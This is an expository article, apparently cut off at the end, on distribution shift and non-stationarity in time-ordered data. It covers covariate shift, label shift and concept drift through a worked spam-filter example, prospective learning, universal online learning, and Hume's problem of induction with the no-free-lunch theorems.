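# Distribution shift and non-stationarity in models trained on time-ordered data

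## How a model's data can change over time

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Some shift is normal when data are ordered in time, because the training examples come from the past, the predictions are about the future, and prices, diseases, habits and language change in between. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that predict electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity, and fail once the climate changes or renewable sources spread.

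Statistics and machine learning both study how data changes over time, but their terminology is inconsistent. The underlying concepts are exact, and there are fewer of them than there are names. "Dataset shift", "concept drift" and "non-stationarity" overlap in meaning but are not synonyms, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists eight names for one kind of shift.

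### Predictors, loss and risk

A predictor is a function that maps an input x to a predicted output. In a mail filter, the input is a message and the output is a label, spam or not spam. The predictor is fitted to training examples, which are pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct output, such as a message and the label a person gave it.

Comparing predictors requires a price for each mistake, and a loss function ℓ sets that price. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give two standard choices. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The squared error, for outputs that are numbers, is the square of the gap between the predicted and the true value. The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on data from a stated source. If P(x, y) is the probability distribution of that source, meaning the probability of each combination of input and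 output, then

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where the pair (x, y) comes from P.

Under 0–1 loss the risk is simply the error rate that f would have over an endless supply of examples from P.

Anyone who knew P could write down the best predictor without any training data: for each input, output whichever label is more probable. Even that predictor usually makes mistakes, because the same input can go with different outputs. A height of 1.80 metres, in an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, does not settle whether a person is male or female. In practice nobody knows P. A learning algorithm has only n training examples, from which it can compute the empirical risk, the average loss on those examples:

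(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Many learning algorithms use empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the function with the lowest average loss on the training data from a set of candidates.

The chosen function's average loss on the training examples is too low to be a reliable guide to its performance on new ones, because the algorithm picked the function for its low loss on those training examples. A function that just stored every training example could have a training loss of zero. The usual remedy is to test the function on a held-out set of examples that are not used to fit it or to choose the algorithm's settings. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, compares this independence to a warranty that lapses if the test examples have influenced the training.

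If each held-out example is drawn from P independently of the training data, the finished predictor's expected loss on each one is R(f), so its average loss over all of them also has expectation R(f). In the terms of *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), the average loss of a fixed predictor is an unbiased estimate of its risk. More examples make the estimate more precise. With a true error rate of 20% and 1,000 independent held-out examples, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1000), or about 1.3 percentage points.

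The held-out average estimates the risk on the distribution that produced the held-out examples, so it holds for next year only if next year's examples come from the same distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state explicitly that in the standard theory there is no time parameter, the order of the examples has no meaning, and the distribution P is fixed. As a result, a model can score well on held-out data from its training period and still fail on later inputs, as Holzinger and Colletti (2026) point out in *Drift Happens*.

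### Data as a sequence

The held-out estimate relies on the examples being independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution, as with successive tosses of one coin. Several weaker assumptions exist, and they differ in how much they allow the order of the data to matter.

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its examples does not change their joint probability. Suppose you pick one of two coins at random, a fair one or one with two heads, and toss it repeatedly. Every ordering of the same results is equally probable, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the early tosses give evidence about which coin you picked. The chance of heads on the first toss is 3/4, but after one head, the chance of another is 5/6. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the general result that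 exchangeable items are identically distributed but need not be independent.

De Finetti's theorem shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a distribution were first picked at random and the examples were then drawn i.i.d. from it. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) therefore treats exchangeability and i.i.d. as equivalent assumptions for such sequences. The paper also repeats a colleague's remark that 97% of work in statistics and machine learning assumes "a bag of exchangeable goodies". The figure is surely not meant literally, but the image is accurate, because a bag has no order and the dates on its contents make no difference.

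A stochastic process is a sequence of random variables, such as daily temperatures or monthly prices, indexed by time and with a joint distribution. Dates matter in such a sequence, so exchangeability is usually too strong an assumption. *Laws of Large Numbers and Stochastic Processes*, an online text on economic time series, therefore uses stationarity instead. A process is stationary if its joint distributions do not change when the time origin moves. In a stationary series of daily temperatures, any seven consecutive days have the same joint distribution as any other seven.

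A sequence can be stationary without being exchangeable. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be up or down on the first day, and keeps its state from one day to the next with probability 0.9. The run "up, up, down" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, while the reordered run "up, down, up" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. Reordering the states changes the probability, so the sequence is not exchangeable. It is still stationary, because the probability of any given run is the same whichever day the run starts.

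Seasonal series are not stationary. For example, the daily maximum temperature in New York has a very different distribution on July 21 than on December 20. A random walk is also non-stationary, because its steps accumulate. Lancaster University's *Linear models for non-stationary and seasonal time series* defines it by xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where eₜ is an independent random step with mean zero. The spread of possible values grows with the square root of time, so it is twice as wide after 400 steps as after 100.

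The seasonal series and the random walk each have something that stays constant. In the seasonal series, December 20 of one year at least approximately resembles December 20 of another. In the random walk, the steps all come from one distribution, even though the level drifts over time. A forecaster can therefore work with stationary data by comparing the same dates across years in the first case, or by predicting the change instead of the level in the second.

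A stationary process is ergodic if its averages over one long run equal its expected values. Tosses of one coin are ergodic because the share of heads settles at the coin's true probability of heads. The two-coin sequence is stationary but not ergodic because the share of heads settles at 1/2 or 1, depending on which coin was chosen, rather than at the expected value of 3/4. People who work with dated records have only one run of history to learn from, so ergodicity affects when they can learn from data that are not i.i.d.

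### Three kinds of shift

Let Pₜ(x, y) be the distribution of inputs and outputs at date t. Distribution shift between dates s and t means that Pₛ and Pₜ differ. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) describes the forecaster's task as fitting a model to observations up to time T, then keeping the expected loss low on later observations, which follow a different distribution.

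The standard classification rests on a piece of elementary probability. Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) × P(x) = P(x|y) × P(y).

P(x) is the distribution of inputs, P(y) is the frequency of each output, P(y|x) is the probability of an output given the input, and P(x|y) is the probability of an input given the output. The kinds of shift differ in which of these four change and which stay fixed.

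Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays fixed (statisticians call inputs "covariates"). González and colleagues give the example of a program that tracks opinion about a politician on Twitter. In 2017 Twitter raised the maximum post length from 140 to 280 characters. Longer posts became common, but the same text still expressed the same opinion.

Label shift is a change in how often each output occurs, P(y), while the distribution of inputs for each output, P(x|y), stays fixed. In another example from González and colleagues, a program trained on handwritten decimal digits is then used on binary numbers, so its inputs are only zeros and ones, in the same handwriting.

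Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the relationship between inputs and outputs. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) give an example from medical diagnosis in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. When a new strain of an illness emerges, it changes how likely different diseases are given the same symptoms. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept drift perhaps the hardest kind of distribution shift to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a supervised model (one trained on inputs with known outputs) tries to estimate.

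Papers use drift terms differently. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that many authors call any change in P(x, y) concept drift. These authors call it "real" drift when P(y|x) changes and "virtual" drift when only P(x) does. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in P(x), whether or not P(y|x) also changes, and reserves "pure covariate drift" for cases where P(y|x) stays the same.

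The kinds of shift also overlap. Label shift nearly always changes P(y|x) as well. For example, if spam becomes rarer overall, a suspicious message is less likely to be spam than it was before. González and colleagues distinguish label shift from concept drift by checking P(x|y), which stays fixed under label shift and changes under concept drift. Holzinger and Colletti observe that real data often show several kinds of shift at once.

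The classification also depends on which inputs are recorded. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give more often to severe cases, where severity also lowers the chance of recovery. In a hypothetical example, treated patients recover 80% of the time if their illness is mild and 40% of the time if it is severe. If the share of severe cases among the treated rises from 25% to 75%, recovery among the treated falls from 70% to 50%, even though the treatment works exactly as before. This is covariate shift for a model that has severity among its inputs, because recovery given treatment and severity has not changed, but it is concept drift for a model without severity.

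### A worked example

Let x = 1 if a message contains a link and x = 0 if it does not, and let y = 1 if the message is spam. In the training data half of all messages contain a link, so P(x=1) = 0.5. Of the messages with a link, 90% are spam: P(y=1|x=1) = 0.9. Of those without, 30% are: P(y=1|x=0) = 0.3. The filter predicts y = x, which is to say that it marks a message as spam exactly when there is a link. That is the best rule for these numbers. It errs on the 10% of linked messages that are legitimate and on the 30% of unlinked messages that are spam:

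0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05 + 0.15 = 20%.

Now let links become rarer, so that P(x=1) falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes. This is covariate shift, and the error becomes

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.02 + 0.24 = 26%.

The filter is no worse on any given message. It simply receives more of the messages on which it was always weak.

For label shift the other factorization is the convenient one. Spam makes up 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of the training data. Among spam, the share without a link is 0.15 / 0.6 = 25%, and among legitimate messages the share with a link is 0.05 / 0.4 = 12.5%. These are the filter's two error rates given the true label, and label shift leaves them alone. If spam falls from 60% of messages to 30%, the error is

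0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.075 + 0.0875 = 16.25%.

The data have shifted and the filter has improved, without anyone touching it.

Finally, start again from the training data and let legitimate senders take to using links, so that P(y=1|x=1) drops from 0.9 to 0.4 while half of all messages still contain a link. This is concept drift, and the error more than doubles:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30 + 0.15 = 45%.

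The table adds one column, the error of the best possible rule for each new situation.

| Situation | Messages with a link | Spam among messages with a link | Spam among messages without | Filter's error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 90% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Covariate shift | 20% | 90% | 30% | 26% | 26% |
| Label shift | 31.25% | 72% | 10.9% | 16.25% | 16.25% |
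| Concept drift | 50% | 40% | 30% | 45% | 35% |

The kind of shift therefore does not determine whether the error rises or falls. If links had become more common, with P(x=1) rising to 0.8, covariate shift would have reduced the error to 14%. Concept drift can also reduce the error. If the share of spam among messages without links fell from 30% to 10%, with the rest of the training figures unchanged, the error would halve to 10%.

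The error rate can rise because the task has become harder, because the model's rule is out of date, or both. The last column separates these two causes. Under the covariate shift above, the task has become harder, but the filter is still the best available rule for an input that records only whether a message contains a link, so retraining it on new data of the same sort would gain nothing. Under the concept drift, a filter that let every message through would err only 35% of the time. So 15 of the 25 percentage points of extra error come from the task becoming harder, and 10 come from the outdated rule. Retraining on the same input could remove only those 10 points.

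### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Shifts also differ in how they arrive. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) describes the patterns as one source of data giving way to another, and a single formula covers most of them. If P is the old distribution and Q the new one, let

Pₜ = (1 − aₜ) × P + aₜ × Q,

where aₜ is the share of the data at date t that comes from the new source.

In sudden drift, aₜ jumps from 0 to 1. Khan and Sadaoui cite the change in consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In gradual drift, aₜ climbs over weeks or years while both sources are active, as when customers move one by one to a new product. In recurring drift, aₜ returns to 0 and the old pattern comes back, as with shopping habits before and after the holidays. Some authors add incremental drift, a slow passage through many intermediate distributions with no clear boundary between old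 and new. This describes a changing climate better than a mixture of two sources does. The labels vary here too, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) includes "abrupt" and "immediate" among the synonyms for "sudden".

The risk of a fixed predictor changes linearly with the share of data that comes from the new source. If the mail filter's data shifts gradually from the training data to the drifted data, and aₜ is the share of messages from the new source at date t, the filter's error is (1 − aₜ) × 20% + aₜ × 45%. This is 22.5% when a tenth of the messages come from the new source and 32.5% when half do, so a gradual change is easy to mistake for noise in its early stages. A recurring change can be hidden by averaging over time. If the drift occurs only in December each year, and every month brings the same number of messages, the filter's error over the whole year is about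 22%, only two points above its error in training, even though its error in December is 45%.

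## What a trained model assumes about time

Averaging over dates can hide a change during training as well as in testing. Empirical risk minimization uses the average loss, which is the same whatever order the examples come in, so an example from ten years ago counts as much as one from last week. Most training programs also shuffle the examples into small random batches and adjust the model's parameters after each batch. Shuffling keeps a run of similar examples from skewing the parameters, but it also removes the order that would show which way the data were moving.

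In the mail filter example, 90% of messages with a link were spam before the concept drift, and 40% were afterwards. If half of the training messages come from each period, 65% of the linked messages in the shuffled data are spam, and the best single rule is still to mark every linked message as spam. That rule is wrong on 45% of new mail, ten percentage points more than the best rule for new mail. The training data contained evidence of the change, but it was lost when the two periods were averaged.

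A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. Unless the date is one of its inputs, the model is a time-agnostic predictor, which gives the same output for the same input at every date. This does no harm as long as the relation between input and output in the data stays the same.

Data preparation adds further assumptions. Forecasters often normalize a series by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation, which relies on the level of the series staying stable. Suppose daily electricity demand averaged 500 megawatts in training, with a standard deviation of 50. A day at 600 megawatts enters the model as +2, which represents unusually high demand. If average demand later rises to 600, an ordinary day also enters as +2. Subtracting the mean of the latest month instead would bring an ordinary day back to 0, but it would also remove the level of demand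 from the model's input, which is harmless only if the level does not matter.

Many forecasting models also use a fixed look-back window, predicting the next value from the last w values with the same function at every date. This assumes that the distribution of the next value, given the last w, never changes, and that older values would not improve the forecast. For example, a shop's model might use only the last seven days of sales. If a week in June and a week in December have identical sales, the model must give the same forecast after both, even though only the December week is followed by Christmas.

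Differencing replaces each value in a series with its change since the previous one, which moves the assumption of stationarity from the levels of the series to its changes. It works for a steady upward trend as well as for a random walk, because the changes have a constant average. If a series grows by a steady percentage, the forecaster has to take logarithms first, because the changes grow with the level. At 5% a year, the series rises by 5 when it is at 100 and by 10 when it is at 200. Differencing makes matters worse if the series is only independent noise around a fixed level, because the differences have twice the variance of the original values.

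### Word order and historical order

Developers train most language models to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The training loss is a double sum:

sum over documents of [sum over positions k of −log p(token k | tokens 1 to k−1)].

Next-token prediction makes heavy use of word order within a document, through the inner sum, but no use of the chronological order of the documents, because the outer sum is the same whichever document comes first. For example, swapping a report on one election with a report on the next, four years later, leaves the outer sum unchanged.

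Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *TiMoE* that standard pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, merges all periods into a single model. They argue that this makes it hard for a model to separate what was true from what is true now. They instead trained separate models on two-year slices of a web collection from 2013 to 2024, but used each document's date only to assign it to a slice. Within a slice, they joined the documents end to end with a marker between them and cut the result into sequences of 1,024 tokens.

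A model can still infer roughly when an article was written if the text mentions the year or a serving president, and it may continue that article differently from one written in another year. Without such clues, the model can only predict a blend of the periods in its training data.

### Predicting text forwards and backwards

Researchers have asked in several studies whether language has an "arrow of time", meaning a direction of reading. In theory, a forward model and a backward model that had both learned the true distribution would have the same total loss, because the probability of any text factors in both directions: P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b|a) = P(b) × P(a|b). The token losses add up to −log P(text) either way.

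Perfect forward and backward models would spread the loss differently over the tokens. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) uses the example of the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written out in full, such as 3 × 4 = 12. Predicting forwards, the model has a loss of ln 9, about 2.2, on each factor and none on the answer, because the factors determine it. Predicting backwards, it has a loss of 1.91 on the final 2, 1.10 on the 1, 1.39 on the 4 and none on the 3. The total is ln 81, about 4.4, in both directions.

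Papadopoulos and colleagues then trained pairs of models that differed only in reading direction, and found a small, consistent gap in loss. For models with 405 million parameters and 256 tokens of context (the text a model can use at once), the average loss per token in English was 2.880 forwards and 2.902 backwards, which is 0.76% higher. In French the backward loss was 2.65% higher. Loss was also lower forwards in nine other languages, including Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese. The gap grew with context length and, broadly, with model size, though the smallest English model, with 4.9 million parameters, did slightly better backwards. The researchers also reversed the text before building its tokens, in case the tokens themselves favoured one direction, and the gap stayed the same.

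Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, found an effect in the same direction at a larger scale. Their models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, trained from right to left on 435 billion tokens, learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss than matched forward models.

The true distribution has no such gap, so the gap must come from what models can represent or learn. Papadopoulos and colleagues propose that some relations are easy to compute in one direction and hard in the other. They trained models on lines that gave two prime numbers and then their product. A model predicting forwards has to multiply, while one predicting backwards has to factor, which is much harder. The lowest possible loss was about 17.6 per line in both directions, but the forward model's loss fell to 22.2 and the backward model's only to about 30. This shows that a difference in computational difficulty alone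 can create a gap. Ordinary language plausibly contains enough relations of this sort to explain its own, much smaller gap, but this is a conjecture.

A sequence can also be equally predictable in both directions without being reversible. Suppose a light repeats red, green, amber. A model of this sequence would assign zero probability to the reversal, red, amber, green, but a model trained on the reversal would predict it perfectly. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) draws this distinction for text, which has the same lowest attainable loss in both directions even though its reversal has a different distribution. The choice of measurement therefore matters. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) separates experiments that train a second model on reversed text from those that score reversed text with the original model. In the second kind, the score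 mostly reflects the broken grammar of the reversed text.

These results concern the order of words within a document, not the order in which people wrote the documents. The forward and backward models learned from the same documents, without regard to their dates. A backward model processes a 2015 article from its last word to its first, which teaches it nothing about predicting 2014 from 2015.

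### Prospective learning

In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) set out a theory in which the date matters. The data (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … come from a stochastic process instead of a fixed distribution. At date t, the learner has seen the first t pairs and outputs a sequence of predictors, h = (h₁, h₂, …), one for each date. This is equivalent to a single function of the date and the input. A time-agnostic predictor is the special case in which every predictor in the sequence is the same.

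The risk also looks ahead. The future loss of h is its average over all later dates,

(1/τ) × [ℓ(hₜ₊₁(xₜ₊₁), yₜ₊₁) + … + ℓ(hₜ₊τ(xₜ₊τ), yₜ₊τ)], as τ grows without limit,

and the prospective risk is the expected value of that average, given the data up to t. If the average never settles, the definition uses the highest level to which it keeps returning. The benchmark is the lowest prospective risk that any sequence could have, chosen on the same data by someone who knew the process. A strong prospective learner gets as close as desired to this benchmark, with high probability, once it has enough data. A weak one only beats chance by some fixed margin.

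The simplest example has no informative input at all. Write Bernoulli(p) for an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Let the outcome be Bernoulli(0.2) on odd days and Bernoulli(0.8) on even days. Over many days half the outcomes are 1, so the pooled data look like a fair coin. A time-agnostic predictor that always outputs 0 errs on 20% of odd days and 80% of even days:

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50%.

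Always predicting 1 gives the same error rate. Predicting 0 on odd days and 1 on even days gives an error rate of 20%, the lowest possible.

More data cannot help the time-agnostic learner here, because none of the rules it can choose from is good. De Silva and colleagues prove that time-agnostic risk minimization can fail even as a weak learner. In their construction, the correct label for every input flips at each step, so any fixed rule is right half the time, which is no better than chance. In a milder case, there are three equally common inputs and only one has a label that flips. A fixed rule can get the other two right, but it must be wrong on the flipping input half the time. Its error is then 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six, which is better than chance but still short of the benchmark, a time-aware rule that makes no errors.

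### When the time-aware version converges

Prospective empirical risk minimization chooses a sequence of predictors, such as "0 on odd days, 1 on even days", instead of a single predictor. The learner picks the sequence that would have done best on past data. De Silva and colleagues prove that this is a strong learner for a finite family of possible processes under two conditions.

- The set of candidates grows with the data, and the best candidate's risk approaches the benchmark.
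- The past losses of the candidates come to match their long-run future losses, for all candidates at once, with a gap that shrinks to zero. (The measure of past loss is the highest value of the running average over a range of dates, and that range moves later as data accumulate.)

The second condition requires the past to resemble the future. The data may change, but the ranking of the candidate sequences on past data must hold for future data. In the alternating example, the distribution changes from one day to the next, but the alternation stays fixed. Treating each pair of days as one observation would give ordinary i.i.d. data.

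A further theorem shows that suitable settings exist whenever some countable list of candidates contains sequences close to the benchmark. This covers periodic processes, even if the learner does not know the period. If the period T is known, the learner can split the task into T ordinary learning problems, and the amount of data needed grows at most in proportion to T. That amount can still be large, since daily data with a yearly cycle make 365 problems, each with one new example a year, unless the learner assumes that neighbouring days are alike.

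The guarantee holds only after some date, which may be very late. Suppose the family contains one process that alternates forever and another that alternates until day 10,000 and then always gives 1. The theorem covers this family, but the two processes are identical before day 10,000, so no learner can distinguish them from earlier data and the guarantee cannot take effect before then. The learner's settings also depend on the family, so someone has to specify the possible processes in advance.

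A learner that assumes less needs more data. In simulations of the alternating example, De Silva and colleagues also tried a learner that did not know the two probabilities add up to 1, and another that did not know how often the distribution changed. Both reached the 20% benchmark, but more slowly.

### Predictable change, unpredictable stationarity

The alternating data are non-stationary and fairly predictable at any distance. A Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, can be the reverse. De Silva and colleagues use a chain with two states, 0 and 1, that stays where it is with probability 0.1 and switches with probability 0.9. If its first state comes from a fair coin, the chain is stationary. (They start it differently, but it settles into the same long-run behaviour.)

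Someone who knows today's state can predict tomorrow's with an error of 10%, by betting on a switch. The day after, the best bet is a return to today's state, with an error of 18%. In general the lowest error k days ahead is

(1 − 0.8ᵏ) / 2,

which is about 34% at five days, 45% at ten and 49% at twenty. Today's state ends up carrying no information about the distant future. The prospective risk is an average over an endless future, so the first few good days count for nothing and the risk is exactly one half. No learner can improve on that, however much data it has.

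The long-run average is a harsh standard for such a process. If near-term losses count more, the early predictability shows. Let the loss k days ahead have weight 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, so that tomorrow has weight 0.1, the day after 0.09, and so on. The weights add up to 1, and the lowest possible risk is

0.5 − (0.1 × 0.8) / (2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8)) = 0.5 − 0.08/0.56 ≈ 0.357.

A forecaster who sees each outcome before predicting the next does even better, maintaining an error of 10% indefinitely. The same chain can therefore be almost fully predictable, somewhat predictable or unpredictable, depending on how far ahead the forecaster must predict and how often new data arrive.

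Stationarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for prediction. Non-stationary data can be predictable if the change follows a rule that a learner can find, while the flips of a fair coin are stationary but unpredictable. A forecaster can use a stationarity test to check whether old data describe the present, but the test does not measure how well anyone can forecast.

### Experiments with time-aware learners

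De Silva and colleagues tested the theory on sequences of image-recognition tasks in which the meaning of the labels changed every ten steps, in a repeating cycle. A neural network with the date as an extra input approached the lowest possible risk. Three methods that ignored the date, including one refitted to all past data and one updated continually on the newest examples, did far worse.

The network received the date as sine and cosine waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. The tasks repeated every 40 steps, so one of the waves had exactly the right period, which helped the network. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, compared waves with powers of the date (t, t², t³ and so on) on two kinds of data. The waves worked best when two tasks alternated, and the powers worked best when the task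 moved steadily in one direction. Each did poorly on the other kind of data. Even when a model is given the date, its designers still have to choose what kind of change to expect.

The follow-up describes its results as preliminary. Decision trees learned prospectively about as well as neural networks, and a network that saw each example only once needed about ten times as many examples. In a simulated foraging task, food appeared in turn at two places. An agent that knew the time learned to leave one place early enough to reach the other when food there peaked, but a standard learning agent did not.

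De Silva and colleagues also tested language models on the coin and Markov examples in 2024. They gave Llama-7B and Gemma-7B a description of the process with between 1 and 100 past outcomes, and asked for the 20 most likely next ones. The error did not fall with more past outcomes, even for independent tosses of a single biased coin, where always predicting the more common outcome is enough. The models also failed to simulate ten tosses with a 75% chance of a 1. The probability they gave to a 1 ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5. A version of ChatGPT handled the single coin correctly but not the other two processes.

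De Silva and colleagues do not think these tests settle whether language models can learn prospectively. The main tests used one style of prompt and two small models, both more than two years old by late 2026, so the results are poor evidence about current systems.

### Learning when the inputs never settle down

Prospective learning allows the relation between input and output to change, but restricts the possible processes to a finite family. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) instead allows the inputs to come from any stochastic process, but requires the output to be a fixed, noiseless function of the input. In standard terms, this is covariate shift of any severity with no concept drift. The goal is a learner whose long-run average loss goes to zero whatever that function is.

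Hanneke found the exact condition under which a model can still learn if it receives no correct outputs after training. For every sequence of input sets that shrinks to the empty set, with each set contained in the one before, the expected long-run share of inputs that fall in the k-th set must go to zero as k grows. Equivalently, for any division of the possible inputs into a list of regions, the share of future inputs from regions absent from the training data must vanish as the training data grow.

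Every stationary process meets this condition, and so do some that are far from stationary. For example, the input might alternate between two values in blocks, each about twice as long as everything before it. The share of either value then swings between about one quarter and three quarters forever, so neither has a long-run frequency, but a learner still needs to see each value only once.

The process 1, 2, 3, … fails the condition because every input is new. Calendar dates never repeat either. A learner that takes the date as an input and allows any function of it can learn nothing about tomorrow, because any past record is compatible with any future one. The time-aware learners above succeed only because they consider a restricted set of candidates, such as periodic sequences.

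A familiar method may fail even when learning is possible. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the most similar training example, works for all i.i.d. data, but Hanneke constructed a process that meets the condition where the rule keeps making mistakes. He also proved that, for a sufficiently rich set of inputs, no single method that stays fixed after training succeeds on every process where some fixed method could. A method that keeps adjusting to new inputs, even without their outputs, can succeed on all of these processes.

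More processes become learnable if the learner sees the correct output after each prediction. Suppose the input is 1 for a day, 2 for the next two days, 3 for the next four, and so on. A model fixed at any date will soon receive only unfamiliar inputs, but one that learns from each correct output errs at most once per block, so its error rate goes to zero as the blocks lengthen. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, proved Hanneke's conjecture about exactly which processes are learnable in this setting. However the inputs are divided into a list of regions, the number of regions visited must grow more slowly than the number of predictions. A slightly modified nearest-neighbour rule then succeeds whenever any method can. It deletes a stored example once it has served as nearest neighbour twice, so that no misleading example can cause errors indefinitely.

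Restricting the function makes learning possible under even more data-generating processes. Suppose the output is 1 exactly when the input passes some unknown threshold. On the inputs 1, 2, 3, …, a learner can predict 0 until the first 1 appears and 1 from then on, making at most one mistake. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (Hanneke and Wang, 2025) determines which classes of yes-or-no functions are learnable in this way under every process. Thresholds are among them, although no single learner works for all processes. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) gives a matching criterion for functions with more than two possible outputs.

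Hanneke proved that a forecaster cannot check these conditions on data when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Even with unlimited data, no statistical test can reliably distinguish the processes that allow learning from those that do not, so the forecaster has to assume that learning is possible.

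## Whether past data can justify the assumption

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 that no evidence can show that the future will resemble the past. His argument goes further than any limit on statistical tests because it applies to evidence of every kind.

### Hume's argument

Hume's example is bread, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* recounts. Bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume asked what reasoning leads from the first claim to the second. His argument runs as follows:

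1. An inference from past cases to future ones relies on the principle that nature is uniform, so that cases nobody has observed resemble those that people have.
2. An argument for this principle must rest either on pure reasoning or on experience.
3. Pure reasoning can only establish claims whose denial is a contradiction. In Hume's words, "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change".
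4. An argument from experience would say that nature has been uniform so far and will therefore remain so. That is itself an inference from past to future, so it relies on the principle it is meant to support.
5. No argument therefore supports the principle, or any inference that relies on it.

Step 4 rules out the most natural defence of the assumption, which is that it has a good track record. If a model made good forecasts in each of the last three years, we can treat that as evidence about next year only by making the same assumption again.

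Hume thought people would keep making predictions out of habit, and that the habit may serve them better than reasoning would. Most readers have taken him to be a sceptic, but some scholars, including Don Garrett and David Owen, read him as explaining how people form their expectations, without denying that the expectations are justified.

The best-known illustration is from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then one day wrings its neck instead. If he does so on day 101, the chicken has 100 earlier observations that all agree, and no analysis of them, however careful, would predict the change. If it set aside 20 of those days at random as a held-out set, the prediction "food today" would be right on all 20.

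### The premise that learning theory supplies

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like the chicken's into a probability. If an event has happened on s out of n occasions, the probability that it happens on the next one is (s + 1) / (n + 2). For the chicken, the probability of food starts at 1/2 before the first day and rises with every meal, so it is highest on the morning the chicken dies. It is 2/3 after one meal and 101/102, or about 99%, after 100 meals.

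The arithmetic is correct, so the error must be in the rule's assumptions. Laplace's rule treats the observations as draws with replacement from an urn of black and white balls, and it assumes that every proportion of white balls is equally probable in advance. Such draws are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes exchangeability as a natural formal version of Hume's principle. The chicken's days are not exchangeable, because the killing can follow a hundred meals but cannot come before them.

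Standard learning theory supplies a premise of the same kind, that training and future examples are i.i.d., and much follows from it. Suppose a learner uses empirical risk minimization to choose among N functions on the basis of n examples, with 0–1 loss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the bound: the expected risk of the chosen function exceeds that of the best of the N functions by at most

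√(ln N / 2n).

With 10,000 examples, this is 1.9 percentage points for a thousand functions and only 2.6 for a million.

Although the bound holds for every distribution P, it still depends on an assumption about the world. Like the held-out estimate, it covers next year's data only if P stays the same. The proof does not justify this assumption, and statistical tests cannot either, because they can only compare one stretch of past data with another.

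The philosophers David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster have tried to support the premise by appealing to the best explanation of past regularities. If a coin keeps landing heads, a bias in the coin explains this better than chance does, and the bias will affect future tosses too. One objection is that a law which held only until today would explain the record equally well. Foster replies that a law restricted to one period is more mysterious than one that holds at all times. This reply has some force for the laws of physics, although critics say it assumes what it has to prove. It has much less force for the data that most models learn from, where it is common, and not mysterious, for regularities to end. Twitter's 140-character limit, for example, held for years and then stopped.

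### The no-free-lunch theorems

Step 3 of Hume's argument has a mathematical counterpart in the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a version small enough to prove in full. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible three-day histories. A prediction rule gives a prediction for each of seven possible pasts (no past at all, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules.

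The table compares two of them. Both predict T on the first day. After that, the repeating rule predicts the same outcome as the day before, and the reversing rule predicts the opposite.

| History | Errors of the repeating rule | Errors of the reversing rule |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

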